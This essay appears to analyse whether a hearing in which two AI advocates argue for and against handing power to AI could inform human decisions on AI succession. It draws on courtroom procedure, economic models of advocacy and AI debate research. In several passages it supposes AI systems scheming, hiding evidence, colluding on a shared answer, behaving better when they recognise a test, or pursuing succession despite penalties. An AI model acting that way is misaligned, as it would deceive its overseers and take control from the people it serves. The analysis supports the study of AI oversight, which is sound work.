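# Opposed AI Advocates in Human Deliberation About AI Succession

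## The proposal and the decision it is meant to inform

In AI succession, AI systems replace humanity as the beings who hold power over the future. The term covers futures in which humans die out and futures in which they live on, perhaps very comfortably, while AI systems decide the direction of civilisation. Some people think humanity should choose such a future, and others think it should refuse. One conceivable way to inform the choice is a hearing in which one AI system argues for succession, another argues against it, and human judges weigh the two cases.

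Nobody appears to have held exactly this kind of hearing or published a proposal for it. The hearing combines the adversarial procedure of the courtroom with AI debate, a research protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

### Succession, handover and takeover

Power could pass from humans to AI in more than one way. In a takeover, AI systems seize it against human wishes. In a handover (some writers prefer "handoff"), the people who hold power transfer it deliberately. Power could also shift gradually without any decision to transfer it, as companies, ministries and voters leave more and more matters to machines that handle them better. A hearing would not help against a takeover, and a gradual shift has no obvious moment at which to hold one. A hearing could instead inform a decision about peaceful, chosen succession, which would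 come mainly through handover.

A handover to AI might not look like a surrender of power when it happens. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, describes a route in which governments grant digital minds political rights such as the vote, the digital minds become very numerous, and they eventually make nearly all the decisions. Even a gradual transition like this would include some identifiable choices, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system, and the hearings would be held on those choices.

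Writers use these words differently. The essayist Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reserves "successionism" for the view that humans may disappear if something better replaces them, and uses "handoverism" for the view that humans should survive but entrust their direction to AI. Both count as AI succession in the sense above. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, notes that some people who reject succession by newly built machines would still welcome a future run by transformed humans who had merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres also doubts that ordinary humans would last long beside either kind of successor, because they would use resources that the successors could put to other purposes. If Torres is right, handover is more likely to end in human extinction than its supporters suppose.

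### The arguments for and against

Bentham's Bulldog argues for handover on the grounds that AI systems could be better decision-makers than humans. They could be more virtuous, because developers can try to make them moral, whereas no moral aim guided human evolution. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to cope when technology raises hard choices every week. Much of the essay is about moral error. Nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Future mistakes could also be much larger, because most future minds may be digital and humans may disregard them.

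Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world following a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of a world following the correct one, and that an unguided world, like the one humans run now, would have less than a tenth of that. Together, these guesses imply that continued human control would forfeit more than 99% of the possible value. They depend heavily on the premise that small differences in ethical theory make enormous differences to what counts as a good future. The essay gives an example from population ethics. Under one theory, a world's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, while under a rival theory, an extra happy life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. The best possible world under the first theory might be crowded with lives below that threshold, which would make it bad under the second. Someone who doubts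 the premise has much less reason to want a quick end to human control.

Others reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, as long as people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values its makers intended. People with the most extreme view accept human extinction. Teslo cites Ginevra Lily Davis, whose essay "The Silicon Man" describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

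Bentham's Bulldog does not argue for handing over today, and first wants strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming, or hiding aims of their own. The systems should also be good at philosophy by the standards of professional philosophers, hold stable preferences, remain willing to revise their values for good reasons, and have a record of sound decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company.

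The case against handover concerns who decides as well as how well they decide. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose direction humans no longer set, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to the arrangement. In Teslo's view, people would be well looked after but permanently out of work, with no satisfying account of how they might still be useful to one another. Teslo also doubts that anyone could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, and the whole plan depends on that. The journalist Lovely (2026) is blunter about consent, arguing in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that no one voted for the race to build machines that replace people, and that no one would if given the chance.

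The two sides disagree about why self-government matters. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it produces, since voters already delegate to representatives and few people object to denying children the vote. On that view, much better decisions would justify the transfer. If self-rule matters for its own sake, the objection stands however wise and kind the ruler is. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems direct the rest of the cosmos, but this also assumes that the AI systems would keep the bargain.

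Handing power to AI also raises the question of whether humans could take it back. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule is a commitment too, that humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that AI rule which might pass back to humans is not obviously riskier than human rule which might pass to AI. This symmetry seems doubtful, because humans who keep power can still hand it over later, while humans who give it up can regain it only if more capable systems let them. The legal process the essay proposes for retaking power depends on those systems being willing to return it.

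### The public dispute of late 2026

This argument reached the general press in November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) on the 25th. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The report also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and his view that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the rival company OpenAI, calls the acceptance of handover a "silent consensus". He told Axios that it was extremely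 common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thinks it good.

Rival executives had already publicly opposed handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

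Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He complained that the report had failed to distinguish AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quotes him as saying that his rivals "repeat slogans" about human control without doing anything different in their products.

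The denial did not end the matter. On 1 December Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned readers of Time that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Four days later Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing. Williams also repeated an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. (Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when the essay appeared, so the figure deserves some caution.)

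In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) took the denial as consistent with everything Amodei had said in public, but added that most AI leaders know people do not want handover and have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers less doomed is not to build superintelligence at all. A judge would need to know whether that option was available, because handover compares very differently with a halt to development than with an unstable form of human control.

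### The long reflection and the interested adviser

If a handover might be permanent, humanity has good reason to settle the moral questions first. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls for a "long reflection". He argues that once humanity is reasonably safe from catastrophe, it should take the time to work out what kind of future is worth having before it does anything it cannot undo. Handover is an obvious candidate for delay under this proposal.

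People would probably want help from AI with this reflection. The questions have divided philosophers who spend their careers on them, and most other people hardly think about them. AI systems could examine far more arguments and raise considerations that humans find convenient to ignore. Bentham's Bulldog also wants a period before full handover when humans make most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI, but expects them to disregard the most important advice, because people accept the corrections they mind least. On this view, a human veto over a wise AI resembles a novice's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But anyone can check that Carlsen wins, whereas ethics has no comparable test, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that moral answers seem harder to verify than answers in many other fields.

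Another difficulty is that, unlike most advisers, an AI asked about succession may have a stake in the answer. A "yes" would give power to it or its successors. Bentham's Bulldog considers how people could tell whether an AI's values were objectively good or merely the ones it happened to endorse, and replies that "we ask the AI", once we have some assurance of its philosophical ability. But ability doesn't remove a conflict of interest, just as a brilliant lawyer who stood to inherit an estate would still be a poor choice to rule on the will. The essay does require separate evidence of alignment, but then we would be relying on that evidence, and the AI's own answer would add little.

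A "no" from an AI would not be much more informative than a "yes". Anthropic says that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, so if Claude advised against handover, the advice might reflect that training and be weak evidence about the merits. To guard against power grabs, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading models from different companies to converge on a plan before any handover, with investigators checking for collusion. That would make it harder for one company to insert its own values, but it would do much less to prevent an answer that suited all the models.

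### How the hearing would work

The hearing replaces the single adviser with two advocates. An advocate here is an AI system that argues an assigned side, even if it would answer differently when asked neutrally. The procedure would have five steps.

1. A public body, perhaps a legislature, fixes the motion, which is the exact claim that the advocates argue for and against. It also sets the burden of proof, the rule that says which side loses if the case falls short. A precise motion keeps the advocates from talking past each other, as Amodei and Axios did over what it means to hand decisions to AI.
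2. The organisers assign one AI system to each side. The judges then know that they are hearing advocacy, and do not have to treat either speech as a sincere recommendation. Assignment also guarantees that somebody makes the best case for the unpopular answer.
3. The advocates exchange arguments over several rounds, answering each other's claims and attacking each other's evidence. This is where the hearing should improve most on a single adviser. A human may not notice a subtle error or a missing fact, but an opponent of equal ability might, and has a reason to point it out if it earns a reward for winning, as it does when researchers use debate to train AI systems.
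4. Human judges question the advocates and weigh what they have heard. They do not need to construct either case themselves, only to compare two finished ones, which ought to be easier. Their presence also keeps the judgment in human hands.
5. The judges give a verdict with reasons. It either advises whoever has authority to act or decides the question outright.

An advisory verdict in the last step would go to a parliament or an electorate together with the full exchange, which might be more useful than the verdict because readers could see which objections went unanswered. A binding verdict would let a small panel commit everyone, which invites the complaint about consent that Teslo and Lovely make against handover itself. If the judges wrongly reject a handover, another panel can hear the case again in ten years, though Bentham's Bulldog would count the moral mistakes made in the meantime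 as a harm. If they wrongly approve one, humans may not have the power to call another hearing.

Neither AI debate nor courtroom advocacy fits this question perfectly. Researchers who test AI debate usually choose questions with known answers so that they can check whether the judge was right, but nobody knows the right answer about succession. Courts rely on parties who want opposite outcomes, whereas the advocate against succession would argue that side because the organisers assigned it. As an AI system, it might gain as much from a handover as its opponent.

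## Why courts use opposed advocates, and what tests of the practice found

A court that hears opposed advocates expects each to leave things out and relies on the other to supply what is missing. In this adversarial procedure, the tradition in England and the United States, the parties find and present the evidence while the judge or jury mostly listens. The tradition in continental Europe is inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge investigates. Because both systems are in use, lawyers, economists and psychologists have been able to compare them.

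### Why a judge might do better to listen

*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) compares how Continental and Anglo-American trials treat witnesses. In a Continental trial, the court calls the witnesses. The judge, who has already read a file on what each witness probably knows, asks them to tell the story in their own words and then questions them. The lawyers can ask a few questions at the end. In an Anglo-American trial, each side calls its own witnesses, often after going over the testimony with them, and the other side then cross-examines them. The judge hears two one-sided accounts in turn and, having read no file, would struggle to ask good questions.

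The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought this ignorance was useful. Fuller, quoted by Damaska, wrote that people tend to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". An investigator needs a theory of the case to ask sensible questions, and so has to form one early. The theory then shapes the questions, and the investigator pays more attention to answers that fit it. Judges who know about this tendency can resist it a little, but Damaska doubts that they can get rid of it. Two advocates keep two theories under consideration until all the evidence is in, and a judge who isn't running the inquiry doesn't need to choose between them sooner. The same worry applies to a single AI adviser, which has to decide what to look up and may settle on an answer before it has seen much of the evidence.

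Fuller also thought that some questions do not suit a court. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) argues that the parties to a case take part by offering proofs and reasoned arguments, which only works if there is a definite issue to address. Fuller calls a problem "polycentric" when each part of the answer changes all the others. His example is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. A museum that gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne, so the lawyers have no single issue to dispute. Handover looks rather polycentric, since whether AI systems could safely run the courts depends on who commands the police and who can change the law. Fuller treats this as a matter of degree. A hearing on one transfer of power, with the rest of the government held fixed, would be much closer to an ordinary case than a hearing on the future of civilisation.

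Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, defends opposed advocates mainly as protection for the individual against the state, rather than as a way to find the truth. He contrasts the American defence lawyer with the lawyer for Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, who called no witnesses and never met his client. This argument does not carry over easily to a succession hearing, where the human public has the most to lose but neither advocate works for it. The organisers could partly address this by giving the advocate against succession a human client, such as a citizens' group, that could replace the advocate if it argued badly.

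### Why a lone investigator may stop early

Economists give a different reason for using rivals, based on effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) starts from the fact that a decision is easier to observe than how well someone searched for evidence. Clients therefore often pay lawyers for winning, and voters reward politicians for what they obtained. Such rewards work badly for someone whose job is to find the evidence on both sides.

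Tirole (1993) gives a simple version of the model in *The Internal Organization of Government*. A decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. If there is evidence for only one policy, the decision-maker chooses it. If there is evidence for neither or both, the decision-maker keeps the status quo. Looking for evidence on either side costs K and succeeds with probability *x*.

Suppose that *x* is 60%, and that a lone investigator earns a bonus of 100 whenever the decision departs from the status quo. If the investigator looks only for evidence in favour of A, the expected bonus is 60. If the investigator looks for evidence on both sides, they earn the bonus only when exactly one search succeeds, because two successes cancel out. The chance of that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so the second search takes extra effort and lowers the expected bonus to 48. A bigger bonus for B than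 for A does not help, because the investigator would then look only for evidence in favour of B. Tirole finds that whenever *x* is above one half, no payment that depends only on the decision will get one person to search on both sides.

Hiring one advocate for each side solves the problem. The decision-maker pays each advocate K/[*x*(1 − *x*)] if its side wins, and nothing otherwise. If K is 12, the prize is 50. Each advocate wins when its own search succeeds and its opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time, so the decision-maker expects to pay each one 12, which just covers the cost of its search.

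The argument holds even if an AI system can search with no effort, because 48 is still less than 60. It does depend on paying investigators according to the decision. Tirole points out that if the decision-maker could pay for each piece of evidence directly, one investigator would do as well as two. Developers can sometimes reward an AI system for evidence directly, for example by training it to find checkable facts and scoring it equally for facts on either side. The economic case for opposed advocates is weaker wherever such scoring is possible, and is probably strongest for moral arguments about succession, which nobody knows how to score.

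A later paper in this line, *Partisan Advocates*, allows payment for information as well as for decisions, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. This makes sense if someone who already cares about the result needs less incentive to work for it. That could be a problem in a succession hearing, because the advocate in favour might be enthusiastic about its side while the advocate against was only nominally so.

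Tirole also considers what happens when advocates can hide evidence instead of disclosing everything they find. An advocate for A who finds evidence for B will hide it, and the advocate for B may never find it. The decision-maker then keeps the status quo because the evidence looks evenly matched, an error Tirole calls "excessive balancing". A lone investigator who can hide evidence causes the opposite error. After finding good evidence on both sides, the investigator hides the evidence for one side so that the decision-maker abandons the status quo and the investigator earns the bonus. When the status quo is human control, opposed advocates who hide evidence would tend to delay a justified handover, while a lone investigator who hides evidence could bring about an unjustified one.

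The order in which advocates search also matters. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) models a search over two periods. If the advocate for A finds proof in the first period, the advocate for B can no longer win, only restore the status quo. The advocate for B will keep searching only if the decision-maker also pays for that outcome, which means the advocate is sometimes paid for doing nothing. Letting one advocate finish before the other starts avoids this, because the second advocate's reward can depend on what the first one found, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search. Beniers and colleagues add that when the choice is yes or no and the decision-maker favours the status quo, the case for change should come first, because if it fails, nobody needs to look for objections. A succession hearing run this way would open with the advocate for succession and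 reward the other advocate for defeating particular claims.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that a contest between two parties gives better decisions than an arbitrator who investigates alone, even when that arbitrator knows, on average, as much as the parties do. The contest's advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator draw a conclusion even when neither side has proved anything.

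In an invented example, a builder and a customer disagree about whether a job was sound, and at the start either answer is equally likely. Both can withhold evidence but neither can forge it, a setting economists call verifiable disclosure. If the job was sound, the builder has a 90% chance of being able to prove it with photographs and receipts. If it was faulty, the customer has a 30% chance of being able to prove it. When nobody proves anything, the judge should rule against the builder, because a builder who had done sound work would nearly always have proof. The judge is then wrong only when the work was sound but the builder lacks proof, which is 5% of all cases. An investigator who discovered the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, and guessed otherwise would be wrong in 20% of cases, because finding nothing would give no clue about whether the work was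 sound.

Shin (1996), in a working paper of the same title, describes this as increasing returns to a party's information. Better information gives a party more to show and makes its silence more revealing.

The advantage in the example disappears if the parties are equally likely to hold proof. If each had a 60% chance, silence from both would favor neither side, and the judge would be wrong 20% of the time, as often as the investigator. Two copies of the same AI model with access to the same documents are nearly in this position. Their silence could still be informative where one side's claim, if true, would leave better records than the other's. For example, if an AI system had run a national tax office well for ten years, there would be accounts and audits showing this, and an advocate for handover who produced none would lose the point. Even then, the inference assumes that the advocate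 is trying to win and that the judges have settled who bears the burden of proof.

### Experiments with law students and mock judges

In the 1970s a group at the University of North Carolina tried to test these claims directly. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about self-defence. In the case, two friends who gambled together quarrelled in a tavern. One knocked the other down and threw something at him, and the man on the floor stabbed his attacker with a piece of glass.

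The students had five chances to buy facts about the case, using points they expected to exchange for money. Each extra fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to show the judge. Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on the verdict, and the other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters told each student which role the opposing lawyer had, and set the share of favourable facts among those the student bought at 25%, 50% or 75%.

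Partisans worked harder than neutral lawyers only when the evidence was going against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, partisans bought about 26 facts on average and neutral lawyers about 20. When presenting the case, partisans left out nearly everything unfavourable, while neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mixture they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers together.

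| Lawyers in the pair | Facts found split 50–50 | Facts found split 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | about 50–50 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | about 50–50 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan and one neutral lawyer (partisan's share first) | 60–40 | about 33–67 |

Rivalry therefore made a lopsided case look less lopsided, but still not balanced. It also did not bring out more facts, which is the benefit its supporters most often promise. On average, each kind of pair showed the judge between 18 and 20 different facts, with no reliable difference between kinds. There were only five to ten pairs of each kind, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

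This narrowing helps if the early evidence is lopsided by chance, because the losing side's extra work corrects it. But if the evidence is lopsided because one side is right, the extra work creates a false balance, and the judge underrates the stronger case. An AI advocate could do far more of this extra work than a law student for whom each new fact costs more than the last. It and its opponent could both produce objections almost without limit, until the judges could learn nothing from the number of arguments on each side. They would have to assess the strength of the best arguments, which the experiment did not measure.

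Pairs with one partisan and one neutral lawyer always presented evidence that favoured the partisan, by about ten percentage points. A partisan who started with 75% of the facts ended up with 88% of those the judge saw. A succession hearing could accidentally create the same imbalance if one advocate argued to win and the other conceded every fair point, perhaps because of how its developer had trained it. The judges would then receive a tilted record from what looked like an equal contest.

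Partisans who expected a partisan opponent showed the judge slightly more evidence against their own side than those who expected a neutral one. Lind and colleagues suspect that these students were so keen to win that they mistook bad facts for good ones. Diamond and Zeisel (1977), reviewing Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*, suggest more encouragingly that the students expected their opponent to raise the bad facts anyway and preferred to raise them first. Defence lawyers do this when they ask their own client about a criminal record. *Playing with Fire*, a law review article on the psychology of persuasion, concludes that advocates usually gain by volunteering bad facts early and answering them. If so, the chance that an opponent will find a bad fact can be enough to make an advocate disclose it.

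Diamond and Zeisel also object that real lawyers have many clients, and may neglect a weak case to spend time on one they can win. This is a fair criticism of using the experiment to draw conclusions about courts, but it matters less for an AI advocate, which could give its whole attention to one hearing.

A companion experiment tested Fuller's argument about hasty judgment. Thibaut, Walker and Lind gave student judges fifty statements about a similar tavern fight, half favouring the defendant. They first led some judges to expect guilt by reading them cases in which similar conduct was mostly unlawful. These biased judges were more likely to convict when one person read out all the statements than when a prosecutor and a defender each read out half. The procedure made no significant difference for unbiased judges. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what they hear from a partisan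 and are less guarded when they think a speaker is neutral. That would be a reason to prefer two openly partisan advocates to one AI that presents itself as balanced.

Damaska finds this experiment much less informative than it seems. The judges heard statements apparently meant to be accepted as true, and nobody questioned a witness, so the study was closer to a test of closing speeches than of evidence. The case also had no right answer, so the judges who followed their bias might have been correct and those who resisted it mistaken. An experiment on succession would have the same problem. It could show that a hearing moved people away from their first opinion, but not that it moved them towards the truth. The same research found that whoever spoke last had more influence. If the advocate for succession opened the hearing, as the economics of sequential search suggests, its opponent would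 have that advantage unless the organisers gave both sides a final turn.

The studies of fairness gave clearer results. Thibaut and Walker put students through a mock trial for business espionage, under either an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure, then asked what they thought of it. Participants and observers both preferred the adversarial version. In another study, students in the United States, England, France and Germany all chose it over the alternatives, although France and Germany use inquisitorial courts. Diamond and Zeisel find the international result impressive but doubt that students speak for the public. They also complain that the inquisitorial trials in the laboratory were sometimes parodies. In real European courts, opposing lawyers also propose evidence and question witnesses.

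In the fairness research, participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers, when the lawyer was on their side, and when they had chosen the lawyer, while observers cared only that there were two. If this also holds for a public watching AI advocates, people might accept a succession verdict as fair because two systems had argued, even if both came from the same company and neither had tried very hard.

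A later comparison by Michael Block and colleagues (2000) tested how well each procedure revealed hidden facts, which is closer to the main worry about AI advocates. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the damaging fact, and the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it.

### What courts use besides rivalry

Courts supplement competition between advocates with other safeguards. They can force people to hand over documents, and they allow cross-examination, punish perjury, and impose duties of candour on lawyers. A succession hearing would need equivalent safeguards, and some would be easier than others to apply to an AI.

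Compelled disclosure of documents is the most promising option. In American civil cases each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, and prosecutors must give the defence important evidence that favours the accused. A legislature could likewise order AI companies to give both advocates their test results, incident reports and training records. A human lawyer's notes are usually confidential, but the organisers could record every search an AI advocate ran and every page it opened, and show the record to its opponent. It would be harder to uncover what the model learned in training and never wrote down. Researchers' methods for examining a model's internal workings are still imperfect, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer.

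Cross-examination would be easy to arrange with AI advocates, and in some respects would work better than it does with humans. An AI does not get tired, and an examiner could put the same question to many fresh copies and compare their answers. But Damaska warns that cross-examination can make reliable testimony look doubtful, and quotes an American judge who called it "equally lethal for heroes and villains". A very capable AI examiner might be especially good at making reliable testimony look doubtful. Damaska also observes that narrow questions can keep a witness from saying something important. The human judges should therefore be free to ask open questions, as continental judges do, such as what else the advocate knows about the subject.

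A witness who commits perjury risks prison, but no one knows how to threaten an AI system with anything similar. Developers can penalise false statements during training, which may make a system less likely to lie, but a penalty announced on the day of the hearing may have no effect on a system whose training is over. A system with succession as its goal might also risk almost any penalty to achieve it. It would be safer not to let the AI advocates testify. Lawyers' speeches are not evidence in court, and a hearing could apply the same rule to AI advocates, requiring every factual claim to rest on a document or on a human witness who could go to prison for lying.

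Lawyers' duties of candour are weaker than many people suppose. Lawyers must not lie to a court, and American lawyers must point out binding legal authority against them if the other side has missed it, but they need not volunteer every harmful fact. Tirole notes that nobody expects a defence attorney to reveal information that would help the jury but hurt the client. An AI advocate need not have a client with a right to secrecy, so the organisers could require each side to disclose the strongest evidence against its own case. This duty would be harder to enforce, because a lawyer who breaks the rules may lose a licence and a livelihood, while an AI system built for one hearing has no career to lose. The organisers could plant a damaging document in an advocate's files during a rehearsal and check whether the advocate disclosed it, though a system that recognised the rehearsal might behave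 better there than at the hearing.

All four rules work best when somebody wants to use them. Damaska notes that the parties in an adversarial trial can agree to keep a relevant fact out of the case. Continental courts forbid such agreements, and their judges have a duty to pursue every relevant fact within the charge. A succession hearing could adopt that duty by giving the judges their own human investigators, with a budget and the power to demand documents neither advocate had requested.

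## How the AI debate game is meant to reward honest argument

Lawyers already want to win because they have clients and fees, but an AI advocate has only the motives its training gave it. AI debate is meant to give AI systems a motive to win by rewarding them for winning arguments before a judge. The game's designers hope that the honest side will usually win.

### The rules and the hope behind them

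Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. (Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic.) Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The winner takes the reward. Debate is therefore a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason within the game to help the other. A model trains by repeatedly playing against a copy of itself, much as AlphaZero learned to play Go.

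The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues imagine two players arguing about a photograph that the judge cannot see. The honest player says that it shows a cat, and that a small patch is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has said that it shows a dog, calls the patch a blade of grass. But then there should be more green just above or below it, and there isn't. The liar has to invent something new for every fact that doesn't fit, while the honest player needs to expose only one invention. If debates usually go this way, training will punish lies, and both players will learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true, and that it might hold in some settings and fail in others.

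Irving and colleagues rejected the seemingly safer option of rewarding both players whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could apply. Two players who shared a reward could settle on the same lie, and the judge would see only that they agreed.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image-recognition program, saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. When two players took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them, so this was verifiable disclosure. The liar also had to name the false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest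 player won only 74.4% of the time, because the liar could switch to a false digit that fit the pixels already revealed. A succession hearing has the same reason to commit both advocates to an exact motion before either speaks.

### Settling a large question by checking a small one

The judge in a debate may need to check only a tiny part of the argument. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to divide the count between the two halves of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. They repeat this until they are arguing about a single number.

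| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime and 10 is not |

The judge, who has only had to do a few additions, sees that 9 is 3 × 3 and rules against Alice, so her best strategy was to give the true count at the start. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the first million numbers would take about twenty steps.

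The mathematical result behind the proposal generalises this example. A judge working alone can settle only questions that are quick to answer. Checking one expert's proof extends this only to questions whose answers are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues show that a judge watching a perfectly played debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve it.

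*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped one of the least realistic assumptions, that the honest player could simulate another AI system for an exponential number of steps. In this version, the honest player needs only a manageable number. But, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later pointed out, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that humans could check, instead of focusing on one part of it.

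Some claims about handover would divide as neatly as the primes do. If an advocate says that an AI system ran a national tax office for ten years without serious error, the opponent can narrow the dispute to a year, then a month, then a single payment, and the judge can check the record of that payment. Most of the arguments about handover would be harder to divide. Irving and colleagues say that the method works when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure about conclusions that depend on weighing different kinds of evidence. A judge who had checked the tax record would still have to decide how far success in running a tax office is evidence about running an army.

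### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob wins the prime-counting game because he can always tell which half contains the lie. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when a debater can't. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which nearly every step is true and the false one is very hard to find. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake in a reasonable amount of time.

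Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with factoring. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding them. A liar who says that the number has no factors can split the claim into two parts, that there are none below a certain point and that there are none above it. The honest player knows that one part is false but can't say which without finding a factor, which may be beyond any computer. The judge hears one side say that the argument is sound and the other say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. An honest debater with a long but true argument would face the same complaint from a dishonest opponent.

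A judge might guess which side was bluffing in the factoring example, but Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell in the physics debates. Honest arguments there reached about thirty claims before they were half written out, and a judge often had to be 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can rely on debate only for arguments that are short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few, and that many important decisions aren't supported by such arguments. This is partly because experts know a good deal from long experience that they can't easily break into steps a layperson could check.

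Both sides of a succession hearing look vulnerable to this. The forecast that AI rule would stay benevolent for centuries depends on a long chain of assumptions, and so does the forecast that human rule would end in catastrophe. An advocate could correctly believe that one of the other side's assumptions is false and have no idea which one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. In this protocol, one player, the prover, divides the question into subclaims. The opponent, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to identify the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its estimate is too high or too low. The players repeat the process with that subclaim, and so on, until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

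Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims that must all be true for its conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither player knows which. The estimator says the conclusion is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover starts behind because the estimator has rejected its conclusion, and it can catch up only by showing that an estimate is wrong. If it picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points the other time, for an average gain of zero. Betting that 90% is too high does no better. The dishonest prover therefore loses because it can't point to a mistake, which is also why the honest player lost in the older game.

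The protocol also rejects some true arguments, because it cannot tell a fragile true argument from a false one. An honest prover needs an argument that still holds if each part of it is slightly less certain than it seemed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, so a 5% doubt about each study creates at most a 20% doubt about the conclusion. A chain of a hundred steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to defeat the argument.

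The choice of prover would therefore matter a great deal in a succession hearing, because the prover effectively carries the burden of proof. If the advocate for succession had that role, delicate arguments for handover would fail and humans would keep power. That seems preferable, since a mistaken refusal is easier to undo than a mistaken handover.

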